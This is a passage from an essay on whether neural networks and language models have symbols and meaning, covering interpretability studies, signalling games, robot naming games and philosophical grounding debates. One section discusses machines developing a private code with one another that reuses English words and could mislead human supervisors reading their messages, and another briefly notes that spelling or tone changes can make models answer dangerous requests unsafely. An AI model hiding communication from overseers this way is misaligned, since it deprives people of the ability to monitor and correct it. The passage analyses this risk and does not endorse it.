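Researchers can now look for such mechanisms in networks that nobody designed to have them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an openly available model, on a simple task. The model reads two examples of a pattern, such as "lamp river lamp" and "spoon tax spoon", and then has to complete "cloud boot". The answer here is "cloud", because the examples follow the pattern ABA. If they followed ABB, the answer would be "boot". The researchers picked the words at random, so the model can't rely on associations between particular words. It answered 95% of the problems correctly.

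They traced this to three groups of *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Heads in the early layers mark a word as an A or a B, according to which other word in its example it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B should come next. Heads in the late layers then find the word that has that role in the unfinished example. To check this, the researchers copied a head's output from a prompt in which a word was an A into one in which the same word was a B, and the model's preference moved towards the other answer. They also disabled the heads one at a time. When they started with the heads that had the largest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least relevant heads, it reached zero only after they had disabled nearly all of them.

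This looks a lot like a small program with variables, but the outputs of the first two groups also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model implements an approximate version of the scheme. They suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others, even when the problems have the same logical form.

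In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task with one example instead of two. To test for a symbol, they changed the network's activity at the last word of the example by subtracting the average activity for an A and adding the average for a B, or the reverse. They then measured the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the network gave the other rule's answer after this change. The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were.

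| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Share of words that always had the same role | near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

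The networks' design mattered much less. A plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although nobody yet knows how it represents the roles. The flip rate also depended on the data in a task that required binding, where the network read strings like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". The rate was 100% when any word could be a person or a quality, and 44% when each word could only be one of them.

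These results make the "miracle" much less mysterious. Nobody built the networks to have variables, and they acquired them when the training data left no easier way to get the answer. But when every word always had the same role, networks still scored close to perfectly on ordinary tests, because they could learn which words were As and which were Bs. Those with a vocabulary of 100 then failed when the researchers swapped the roles. So a network can behave as if it had a symbol on all the cases it was trained on, without having one inside. Networks with small vocabularies did eventually develop the symbolic mechanism if training continued long after they had mastered the task, so a symbolic description can also become true of a network partway through its training.

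### Testing the tensor product

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, co-written by Smolensky, tests his proposal more directly. The researchers first guess which fillers and roles a network might be using. They then fit a tensor product equation (with an extra step that may stretch, rotate and shift the result) to the network's activations. Finally, they replace those activations with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gets the right answer. In ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, it did so at least 99.98% of the time.

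The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. The researchers replaced the model's representations of the varying part of each prompt at every layer. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.36% of the unmodified model's.

They also edited single parts. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pattern for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the pattern for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is hard to reconcile with Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts have no causal effect. It also counts against Stich, who expected networks to contain nothing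 that one could add, remove or move like a symbol.

The parts are more spread out than words on a page, though. When the researchers edited only the activations at a word's position, replacing that word with another worked almost as well as without this restriction. Moving the word to a new role worked much worse, because information about structure had spread to the positions of other words.

The networks seem to combine fillers and roles in a regular way, rather than having a separate pattern for every pairing, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object". To test this, the researchers left some pairings out when they fitted the equation and then checked whether it could predict them. It did much better than chance for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

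### Approximation or implementation

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure* argues that the 90.3% figure supports the view that symbols only approximately describe the network's behaviour, but this argument is fairly weak. An edit can fail because the network is only approximately symbolic, or because the researchers guessed the wrong roles. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that some other symbolic description would fit exactly, but nobody has found it yet.

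A second result is harder to answer in this way. Language models gather information about a sentence at the full stop that ends it. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It reproduced 71% of the sentences word for word from the real activations in the model's middle layer, and 96% from the output of the fitted equation, even though it had been trained only on real activations. The most likely explanation is that the real activations have the structure the equation describes, plus deviations that make the sentences harder to reconstruct. Smolensky's view predicts this, because it treats the symbolic description as a cleaner approximation of the network's behaviour.

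The deviations don't quite settle the matter, because they could just be noise. The voltages in a computer chip are noisy too, but we still say that the chip implements its program, because its circuits correct the voltages before the errors can affect the result. Smolensky's view is right in an interesting sense only if the deviations affect what the network does. The traces of particular words in Llama's variables are some evidence that they do, if those traces are why its reasoning varies with the subject. So far, the findings are strong evidence that language models contain something like symbols, and weaker evidence that the models approximate symbolic processing rather than implement it exactly.

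They also come from tasks especially suited to symbolic description, because a short conventional program could do any of the tasks given to GPT-OSS perfectly, which is not true of most uses of language. Symbolic descriptions fit less well elsewhere. According to *Whither symbols*, changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, although they should hardly affect a system that worked on the meanings of the words. Earlier studies of networks that translated English sentences into representations of their meaning found that a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may therefore have regular parts for the combinations it was trained on and still handle new ones badly, so having those parts doesn't guarantee the systematic thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn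 wanted explained.

### Roles, words and who supplies the names

The symbols in these studies are mostly roles, such as "A", "subject" or "adjective of the object". Finding them shows how a model combines "red" with other words, but not that it uses "red" for red things, since a model trained on text with "red" and "Tuesday" swapped would presumably develop the same roles. So an approximate symbol in Smolensky's sense is different from an approximately conventional one.

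In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023), Daniel Silver and Tom Mitchell propose that symbols are primarily tools for communication between agents, and that an agent also uses them to communicate with itself when it formulates or justifies its thoughts. In their view, the thinking itself is subsymbolic, and symbols matter because they characterise these processes rather than because they are the building blocks of thought.

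Smolensky mainly has a theorist describe the network in symbols, whereas Silver and Mitchell have the agent describe itself. Their claim about building blocks looks too strong if it covers the internal roles that Yang and colleagues found, since the model could not do the task without them, but it is more plausible for words. If words describe a process, the description can be wrong. A model that writes "I compared both dates" may be using every word in its ordinary sense even though the computation that produced its answer did not compare them.

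Silver and Mitchell also think that symbols influence learning. A child who hears people call both a poodle and a mastiff "dog" has a reason to look for what the two have in common, much as Harnad's networks came to represent lines as more alike once the lines shared a label. The label, like the foragers' call EAT, has to come from other speakers.

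## The view that symbols arise from conventions among users

A child can learn "dog" from people who already use the word, but that doesn't explain how those people came to share it. Philosophers often study this question with David Lewis's signalling games, in which two players can develop a code that neither had at the start. On the view that grew out of these games, a word gets its meaning from how a group uses it, and a machine acquires the word by becoming one of its users.

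### The smallest signalling game

Suppose it rains half the time, and Ann can see from her window whether it is raining. She shows Ben card A or card B, neither of which means anything at first. Ben has no window, and he chooses whether to take an umbrella. Both score a point if he takes it in the rain or leaves it in dry weather, and otherwise neither scores.

Ann has four possible strategies and so does Ben, which makes 16 pairs. They succeed this often:

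| Ann's strategy | Ben always takes it | Ben never takes it | Ben takes it on A only | Ben takes it on B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A for rain, B for dry | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| B for rain, A for dry | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Two pairs always succeed and two always fail. In the other twelve, either Ann's card doesn't depend on the weather or Ben's choice doesn't depend on the card, so they are right half the time by luck.

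Ann and Ben can find a successful pair without discussing it or thinking about each other. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the usual learning rule in terms of urns. Ann has one urn for rain and one for dry weather, and each starts with an A ball and a B ball. Ben has an urn for each card, and each starts with one ball for taking the umbrella and one for leaving it. Each player draws a ball at random from the urn that applies, does what it indicates, and puts it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

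If their first success comes on a rainy day, with card A and an umbrella, Ann's rain urn then has two A balls and one B, and Ben's A urn has two balls for taking the umbrella and one for leaving it. On the next rainy day they succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, up from 1/2. If the next day is dry instead, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 through card A plus 1/2 × 1/2 through card B, or 5/12 in total. This is down from 1/2, but card B now accounts for three-fifths of it. Using A successfully for rain therefore makes the players more likely to reinforce B than A for dry weather, though neither of them planned this.

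Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that this is enough. With probability 1, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 100%. Their proof follows the quantity

Q = (A for rain × B for dry) − (B for rain × A for dry),

where each term is a share of all the balls in Ann's urns. Q is zero when the proportion of A balls is the same in both of her urns, in which case her card carries no information about the weather. They showed that whenever Q is above or below zero it tends to move further away, so the players don't get stuck with an uninformative card.

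If the players start with one ball of each kind, they reach each of the two perfect codes with probability 1/2. Chance determines which code they reach, because the reward depends only on whether Ben's act suits the weather, and both codes achieve this equally well.

### More states, and messages with parts

With ten states and ten signals there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 perfect codes. Suppose people already use one of them. If two machines learned only from each other and reached a perfect code, the chance that it would be ours is one in 3,628,800. But if one partner already uses our code and sticks to it, only one perfect code is left for the learner, just as fixing Ann's row of the table in the small game leaves Ben only one strategy that succeeds every time. So we can expect a learner to arrive at human usage only if it learns from partners who already have it.

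Simple learners may never reach a perfect code in larger games. Barrett and Zollman (2008) give an example with three states in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*. The sender uses signal 1 for both of the first two states, and either signal 2 or signal 3 for the third. The receiver guesses between the first two acts on signal 1, so they succeed two-thirds of the time. Neither player can improve on this alone. If the sender gave each state its own signal, their success would fall to one-half, because the receiver would still respond to signal 2 as if it meant the third state.

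In 1,000 simulations of the urn rule for each size of game, each lasting a million rounds, the players failed to get close to a perfect code in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Most of the failures with eight states were mild, with success rates between 75% and 87.5%. With a form of forgetting, in which the players added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the failure rate with eight states fell to about 11%.

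Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that in larger games the basic rule can also settle on a code that has synonyms or uses one signal for several states. They add that most common languages have such flaws, so an imperfect code could still resemble a human language quite closely.

The success rate may not show a deeper difference from human language. Suppose a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the type of garment and another its colour, and the receiver has to identify the outfit from both. Freeborn explains that a standard receiver doesn't interpret the two signals separately, even though the code looks compositional, meaning that each message gets its meaning from its parts. If the garment signal is lost, the receiver can't use the colour signal either, whereas an English speaker who hears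 only "red" can still rule out blue.

People who learn artificial languages in experiments pick out the parts and recombine them. Freeborn reproduces this ability in a model by changing only the receiver, so that it also learns from each part. So two players can succeed every time with signals that correspond neatly to "red" and "dress", even though one of them cannot use "red" by itself. Testing them only on complete messages would not reveal this.

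### Robots that name colours

Lewis's players start with a ready-made list of states. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, describes robots that work out for themselves which differences in the world to name. Luc Steels, an AI researcher who ran these experiments in Brussels and Paris, thinks earlier AI failed to do this. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey an order to approach the big pyramid in the next room, but its programmers had defined "big" and "pyramid" in terms of its sensors. Later robots learned words from examples, but people still chose the examples and the words.

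Steels blames some of the dispute on confusion between two meanings of "symbol", which he calls probably "the greatest terminological confusion in the history of science". In a programming language such as LISP, a symbol is a memory address that leads to a name and perhaps some values. Steels calls this a *c-symbol*. An *m-symbol* is a symbol in the older sense used in the humanities, something that stands for a meaning because people have established that it does. A neural network program written in LISP would be full of c-symbols but might not contain any m-symbols.

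An m-symbol belongs to what he calls a *semiotic network*, one individual's whole set of links between objects, words, concepts and the methods for deciding whether a concept applies. People follow these links easily. Someone who asks for "the Bordeaux" is naming a bottle by the wine in it and the wine by the place where it was made, and listeners understand that they don't mean the city. No two people's networks are identical, but conversation keeps them roughly aligned. For example, if one person asks for the wine and another passes the vinegar, both learn something about how the bottles look.

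In the colour guessing game, two robots face a table of colour samples. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits only that sample. If it has no such category, it creates one. If it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer looks up the word and points to the sample it seems to fit. After a success, both robots strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used, and a hearer that didn't know the word guesses its meaning from the feedback. The robots also score the categories themselves in a similar way.

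In a population of 20 agents, communication came to succeed almost every time, and the agents' categories grew more alike. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking about them also learned to distinguish them, but their categories varied much more. Conversation therefore helps when two robots both say "horse" but apply the word to different animals, since they will discover the difference when one of them says "horse" and points at a cow.

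Steels concludes that the grounding problem "has been solved", because nobody gave the agents their words or the categories behind them. This is an advance on robots that learn from labelled examples, but the claim seems too strong. His team decided that the agents would play a naming game, that they would name colours, and what counted as success, and the agents also needed a script for the interaction. Steels also sets aside words like "serendipity" and "holy water", which he thinks perception will never ground. The experiment does establish that a group of machines can create a shared vocabulary for things they perceive.

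"Wabado" is a convention among the robots, but an English speaker would understand it no better than the tomato robot's "zot". In a discussion of the work, Steels said that new agents who join an established population tend to learn the existing system because they encounter its words most often. A robot that joined a human population might learn English words in the same way, but the colour experiment didn't test this.

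Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, want to replace the grounding problem with a "symbol emergence problem". They object that Harnad's version treats the tokens in a mind and the words of a language as the same kind of thing, and that it leaves out how meanings differ between communities and change over time. Their robots would learn a community's symbols by interacting with its members, and would also invent and share symbols.

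Their first complaint relies partly on the claim that brains probably don't contain strictly discrete representations. The variables that Yang and colleagues found in a language model make that argument less persuasive for artificial networks, though those variables weren't words. The second complaint has held up better, because a robot that could always tell which animals were mice would still have had to learn a new meaning when people began to call part of a computer a mouse.

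### A symbol for whom?

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind start from Peirce's idea that a symbol means something to someone. A flag, for example, represents a country only to people who accept the convention that it does, and examining the cloth would not reveal which country it represents. Santoro and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how well a machine takes part in conventions, which they can judge from its behaviour, rather than whether it has symbols.

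The DeepMind view avoids the dispute between Smolensky and Fodor because it requires no particular mechanism inside the machine. It also changes what grounding means. Harnad asked what makes a word mean something to the system itself. On the DeepMind view, a system is one of the word's interpreters to the extent that it can follow, extend and revise the agreement about the word. Harnad could object that this describes what an interpreter does without explaining what makes something an interpreter. That objection probably matters more to a philosopher than to someone who has to rely on the machine's reports.

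Santoro and colleagues list six traits of human symbol use and assess the AI models of their time against them.

| Trait | What it involves | Verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Taking up existing conventions and new ones | The main strength of AI models |
| Constructive | Forming new conventions where they are useful | Some success when prompted, little sign of it in pursuit of a goal |
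| Embedded | Using each symbol in the light of the others around it | Partly present |
| Malleable | Changing a meaning on purpose | Only passive change, through new training data |
| Meaningful | Reasoning from what symbols mean, and explaining the steps | Some grasp of situations, little sign that models understood their own reasoning |
| Graded | Having each trait to some degree | Some symbolic behaviour, well short of fluency |

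One of their own tests asked language models what theoretical particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing have in common (they all involve strings). The models had some success, so the verdict on construction wasn't entirely negative.

Their remedy is to combine powerful learning methods with human social life. Children learn that speakers of their own language will know a word and others won't, and they may disregard a name from an unreliable speaker. A machine could learn such things from large records of human behaviour and from people's reactions to what it does. As a first step they cite a virtual playroom, where one player asks another to do something like bring the blue duck to the bedroom. Agents that learned from more than 600,000 episodes between people could handle words like "it" and "that". They prefer having machines learn from people to having machines interact only with each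 other, because people already show the full variety of symbolic behaviour. The count of codes supports this preference.

### Language models agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) tested how language models behave when they interact only with each other. Each population usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and its last five rounds, but did not mention a wider population.

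Populations using each of the four models converged on one letter, three of them within about 15 population-wide rounds of play. So did populations of 200 and populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

Each model's populations favoured some letters over others, although the letters should have been interchangeable. This happened even when single agents had no detectable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round. They nearly always kept a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. A difference between the letters appeared in the third round, when agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As M became more common, agents met it more often in successful rounds,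 which reinforced it further.

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to find out how many it took to overturn a consensus. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group is enough. For the models, the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The 2% figure came from populations of 48, where one such agent was enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

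These are conventions in roughly Millikan's sense, since agents repeat a letter because of precedent. But the letters didn't stand for anything. Ben needs Ann's card to learn about the weather, whereas these agents only needed to match. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how language models reach agreement than about how they come to mean something by a symbol. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have quite different biases.

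### The 2021 verdict today

The agents' behaviour bears on two of the DeepMind traits. They were clearly receptive, since they adopted a partner's letter after a single failure, without further training. They were also more malleable than earlier models. In 2021, Santoro and colleagues called those models' malleability passive because researchers had to supply the data that changed a meaning. In the letter game, the pressure to change came from other agents, and the convention changed while the models' weights stayed fixed. Still, the agents were only following what had earned points, which is not the same as deciding that a word would be more useful with a different meaning.

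The evidence on construction is weaker. The populations formed a convention, but they picked their letter from a list the researchers had written. The DeepMind team had asked for more, such as a model that invents a term to clarify its explanation or a mathematical concept to prove something new. The letter game gave the agents no reason to invent a term or a concept.

The best recent evidence for embedded use comes from the 2026 experiments that moved words such as "polite" to new roles inside GPT-OSS. They show that the model treats a word according to its place among others, at least within a sentence. Santoro and colleagues also describe a more demanding kind of embedding, in which a system that learns a new concept reinterprets its whole vocabulary. The experiments don't show whether the model would do this.

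Some doubted that models used symbols meaningfully, partly because designers had to arrange every occasion on which a model went back over its own output. Reasoning models have largely removed that reason for doubt, since they write out intermediate steps and continue from them. Fluent explanations don't settle the separate question of whether the models treat those steps as reasons.

These traits come in degrees, so a system doesn't have to show them perfectly. Even adults get only 70% to 90% right in some simple tests of combining familiar parts in new ways. But a behavioural standard depends on the quality of its tests. Some of Li and Webb's networks passed the ordinary tests without having an internal variable, and only swapping the roles of the words revealed this. A defender of the DeepMind approach can reply that the swap was itself a test of behaviour. That seems right, but it means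 that ordinary performance on familiar cases is weak evidence of symbol use.

### When the partners are machines

If meaning comes from a community of users, it depends on who those users are. Language models learn human words in pretraining, so models that talk to each other will at first use those words roughly as people do. The letter experiments suggest that such agreement can be robust or very fragile, and that testing a single agent may not reveal which. Ashery and colleagues didn't include people in their populations, and they list mixed groups as future work.

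Suppose a learner has a fraction p of its conversations with people and the rest with machines that use an incompatible code. If it must use one code for everyone, the human code succeeds in a fraction p of conversations and the machine code in 1 − p. When all conversations are worth the same, the human code is the better choice only if p is more than one-half. But a learner that can tell its partners apart does best by keeping both codes, as a bilingual child does, because it then succeeds in every conversation.

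Such a system would speak ordinary English to people, and its English could easily count as approximately conventional. Those conversations would contain no sign of the code it used with other machines. Somebody who supervised the machines by reading their messages might be badly misled, especially if the code reused English words.

The DeepMind criteria would not treat this as a failure. Santoro and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that invents terminology so that its opponents can't follow its plans, which they count as strong constructive behaviour. The same skill could equally prevent a human supervisor from following those plans. A system could therefore become more fluent with symbols in their sense while becoming harder for people to understand. Their preference for human partners addresses this only as long as people remain the partners whose understanding affects the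 learner's reward.

Pretraining is an unusual case because the model's "partners" are the many people who wrote the text. They already share a code, and nothing the model does during training can change what they wrote. In terms of the small game, Ann's row is fixed, but the model only has to predict which card she will show, not act on the weather.

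## The view that conventional meaning can be learned from text

A language model in pretraining is like someone who has a long record of Ann's cards but no record of the weather. If it rains on half of all days at random, the record is a random series of As and Bs whichever code Ann uses, so a reader can't tell from it whether A stands for rain. If it rains on 70% of days and A stands for rain, about 70% of the cards are As. A reader who already knew how often it rains could then work out the code, but to a reader who didn't, the record would also fit a place where it rains on 30% of days and A stands for dry weather.

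Human text has far more structure than Ann's cards, and many researchers think that a model can learn what words mean from it. One version of this view is that the model learns to use words as people do. Pretraining rewards this, and current models plainly do it for most words in most conversations. A much more controversial version is that the model means something by its words, so that "red" is about red things for the model itself.

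Some critics have argued that a model that means nothing by its words will eventually use them wrongly. If they are right, the second claim matters for the first, so even someone who only wants to rely on a model's words has reason to care whether the second is true.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, gave the best-known argument of this kind in 2020. They imagine two English speakers who live on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. Then it cuts the cable and sends its own replies.

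Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has only the expressions, and they think nobody could work out the intentions from those alone. They therefore expect that a language model's use of language "will eventually diverge from the language use of an agent" whose words express such intentions. For example, if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would not know how to answer.

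Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often answer questions like this one plausibly. In their version of the story, the islanders may never notice the change. The prediction about coconut catapults now looks wrong, though "eventually" allows for failures in rarer cases. The other half of the argument doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs. Even if every reply is perfect, the octopus still doesn't seem to mean coconuts by "coconut".

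Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning. On this theory, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend the audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. Bennett adds that intentions come from goals, and goals ultimately from feelings. People can work out one another's intentions because they have similar feelings and experiences. A language model isn't driven by any such feelings or experiences, so in Bennett's view it doesn't mean anything, and its readers see their own language reflected as if in a mirror. He proposes simulating human feelings as a remedy.

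Both arguments rely on the premise that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière set intentions aside because they ask only whether a model's internal states and outputs can be about anything. One can also accept that a model intends nothing and still think that its words have their ordinary meanings. If the wind carries a "wet paint" sign to a dry bench, the sign still means that the paint is wet, although nobody intends to tell us so. Someone who avoids the bench because of the sign has understood the English correctly.

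### Going around the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but "circumvent" it. The models use text that people have already grounded, so their apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practice. (Floridi is one of the two philosophers who concluded in 2005 that nobody had solved the problem.)

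Their framework compares two ways for a person to answer a question. Someone in situation h, which includes their question and what they already know, can consult reliable texts and interpret them. Call the set of claims that an ideally competent person could draw from the texts P_human(h). Alternatively, the person can prompt a language model and interpret its output, which gives a set of claims P_AI(h). The model succeeds if

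P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if every claim in its answer is also one that the texts would have supported. Any claim outside P_human(h) is a hallucination.

A model meets this standard if the available reliable texts support every claim it makes, even if it leaves things out or says nothing. Suppose the texts say that a town's fire engine is red and carries a ladder. A model that answers "it is red" succeeds, even though it doesn't mention the ladder. If it adds that the engine dates from 1998, and no text supports this, it hallucinates even if the date is right. A false claim can meet the standard if the reliable texts contain the same mistake.

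Two people in different situations may also send the same prompt. If the texts support claims a and b for one person, and b and c for the other, a model that can't distinguish the two people can safely assert only b. Floridi and colleagues say that failures can also come from how a program splits text into tokens, the choice of training data, the training itself, the random choice of output tokens and the reader's interpretation. They regard hallucinations as intrinsic to this design rather than as fixable bugs.

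The framework makes circumvention precise, but it can't by itself prove that models lack meaning. It includes a link for people's direct experience of the world but none for the model, and it makes the user responsible for turning the model's output into claims. Anyone who thinks that the model's own states are about the world would draw the diagram differently. They would reject the premise that grounding requires direct access to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, instruments and other people's reports, although a language model depends on such sources for everything.

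The criticism that a model circumvents Harnad's problem rather than solving it has little force for conventional use. If the text carries human meanings and the model reproduces human usage, a reader can take the model's words in their ordinary sense either way.

### Meaning as a place in a network

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply to the critics, arguing that a concept gets much of its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to other concepts. Understanding "unicorn" means knowing how it connects with "horse", "horn" and "myth", even though there are no unicorns for the word to refer to. On this view, researchers cannot determine whether a model has meanings from its design or training data. They would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

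Some results suggest that models learn relations that match those in the world. In an experiment described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a model trained only on text, some colour words with the codes that computers use to display those colours. The model then gave good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples. Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside language models resembles a standard map of how similar colours look to people. Liétard and colleagues could estimate the locations of cities from several models' internal states, and the estimates were better for larger models.

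Such relations can determine which word goes with which colour. Suppose a model's states for "red" and "orange" are 1 apart, those for "orange" and "green" are 2 apart, and those for "red" and "green" are 3 apart. There are six ways to match the three words with three colours. If the distances between the colours match these, only one of the six preserves them. If two of the distances were equal, two matchings would fit.

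But three towns along a straight road could also lie one, two and three miles apart, so the distances alone don't show that the words are about colours rather than towns. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this objection in general terms, rejecting the premise that relations among representations are enough for meaning. Indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something other than coherence has to explain why a particular network is about our world. A defender could answer that a network with many thousands of words would hardly fit anything else by accident. That seems plausible for an onlooker who can compare the network with the world, but it is less clear how it helps the model, which has only the network.

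### Reference through other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look outside the model for the missing connection between its words and the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to can depend on facts that its user doesn't know. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke similarly described names as passing from one speaker to the next in a chain that leads back to whoever bore the name.

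Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text in a model's training data has a history of this kind. If wind blew sand into the shape of the word "elm", the shape wouldn't refer to any tree. The word "elm" in a forestry manual refers to elms, and a model that learns the word from such texts may inherit its reference. The octopus's signals also come from people who were talking about coconuts, so on this view its "coconut" could refer to coconuts.

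The critics' best response is that the model doesn't belong to the chain of speakers. Kripke required people who pick up a name to intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who names a pet "Napoleon" doesn't intend this, so the pet's name doesn't refer to the emperor. If a model has no intentions, it can't meet the condition either. But the condition may be too strong. Millikan's account of conventions doesn't include it, and a model trained on human text comes close to satisfying her account.

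Harnad rejects inherited grounding. In *Vector Grounding* (2023), a dialogue on his blog, someone suggests that other people's experience grounds a language model's words indirectly, much as blind people learn about colours from sighted people. Harnad replies that blind people's other senses have already grounded enough of their words for descriptions to build on. Language models have nothing comparable, and he writes that their words "are not grounded for them, just for us". He and the externalists disagree about whether each user of a language needs some directly grounded words, or whether it's enough that somebody in the community has them.

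A speaker can also inherit a word's reference without being able to apply the word correctly. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, although he could not tell which trees were elms. A model's word could likewise refer to the right things while the model applied it badly. Externalism is therefore better at explaining what a model's mistakes are about than at showing that the model will make few of them.

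### States selected to track the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the connection with the world is inside the model. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. *Referential grounding* connects a representation with something in the world. *Sensorimotor grounding* links a word to images or movements, and *relational grounding* links it to other words. *Communicative grounding* is the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other, and *epistemic grounding* connects words with a store of knowledge. They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect representations with further representations, whose meaning still needs explaining.

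The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. The system's internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given that state the function of carrying the information. The second condition is needed to explain misrepresentation. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function. Evolution favoured some neurons in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. If one responds when there is no edge, it has failed at its function, so we can say that it misrepresents what is there.

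They argue that a language model meets the first condition because people write about what they see and do, so text carries information about the world to a system that learns from it. For the second condition, they appeal mainly to later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog about the paper, they write that when training selects a model's states for producing accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, so states survive because they carry the relevant information.

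This seems right for training that rewards accuracy, but human feedback rewards what people judge to be accurate. If the judges are wrong about 10% of the questions, a state that tracks the truth leads to the preferred answer 90% of the time, whereas a state that tracks the judges' beliefs always does. Selection would favour the second, which by Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions might be about the judges' beliefs. They could reply that people mostly believe things about fire engines because of fire engines, so the two kinds of state will rarely lead to different answers. Training on answers that a program can check also avoids the problem for some subjects.

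They are more tentative about pretraining alone. Their best example is models trained to predict legal moves in a board game from the moves so far. These models develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, and researchers can change a model's next move by changing those states. Tracking the board works very well for predicting legal moves because the earlier moves determine the position exactly. But most text doesn't determine the facts it describes, and a model can often predict the next word from common patterns in writing.

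Critics of this account mostly reject the premise that information plus selection amounts to meaning. One reader of the post objected that a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing. This objection doesn't apply to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, because they don't claim that models understand anything. Another reader asked why the states of simple controllers, such as oven thermostats, wouldn't also have meaning, since engineers choose their settings because those settings guide the device successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states represent the temperature in a very thin sense, but then referential grounding would be much less than what many people want "meaning" to be. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but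 holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Harnad thinks that people who use a history of selection to explain how words connect to things are answering a different question. For him, the connection between "apple" and apples is the ability to recognise and handle apples, and no history of selection can replace that ability.

### Two tokens for one book

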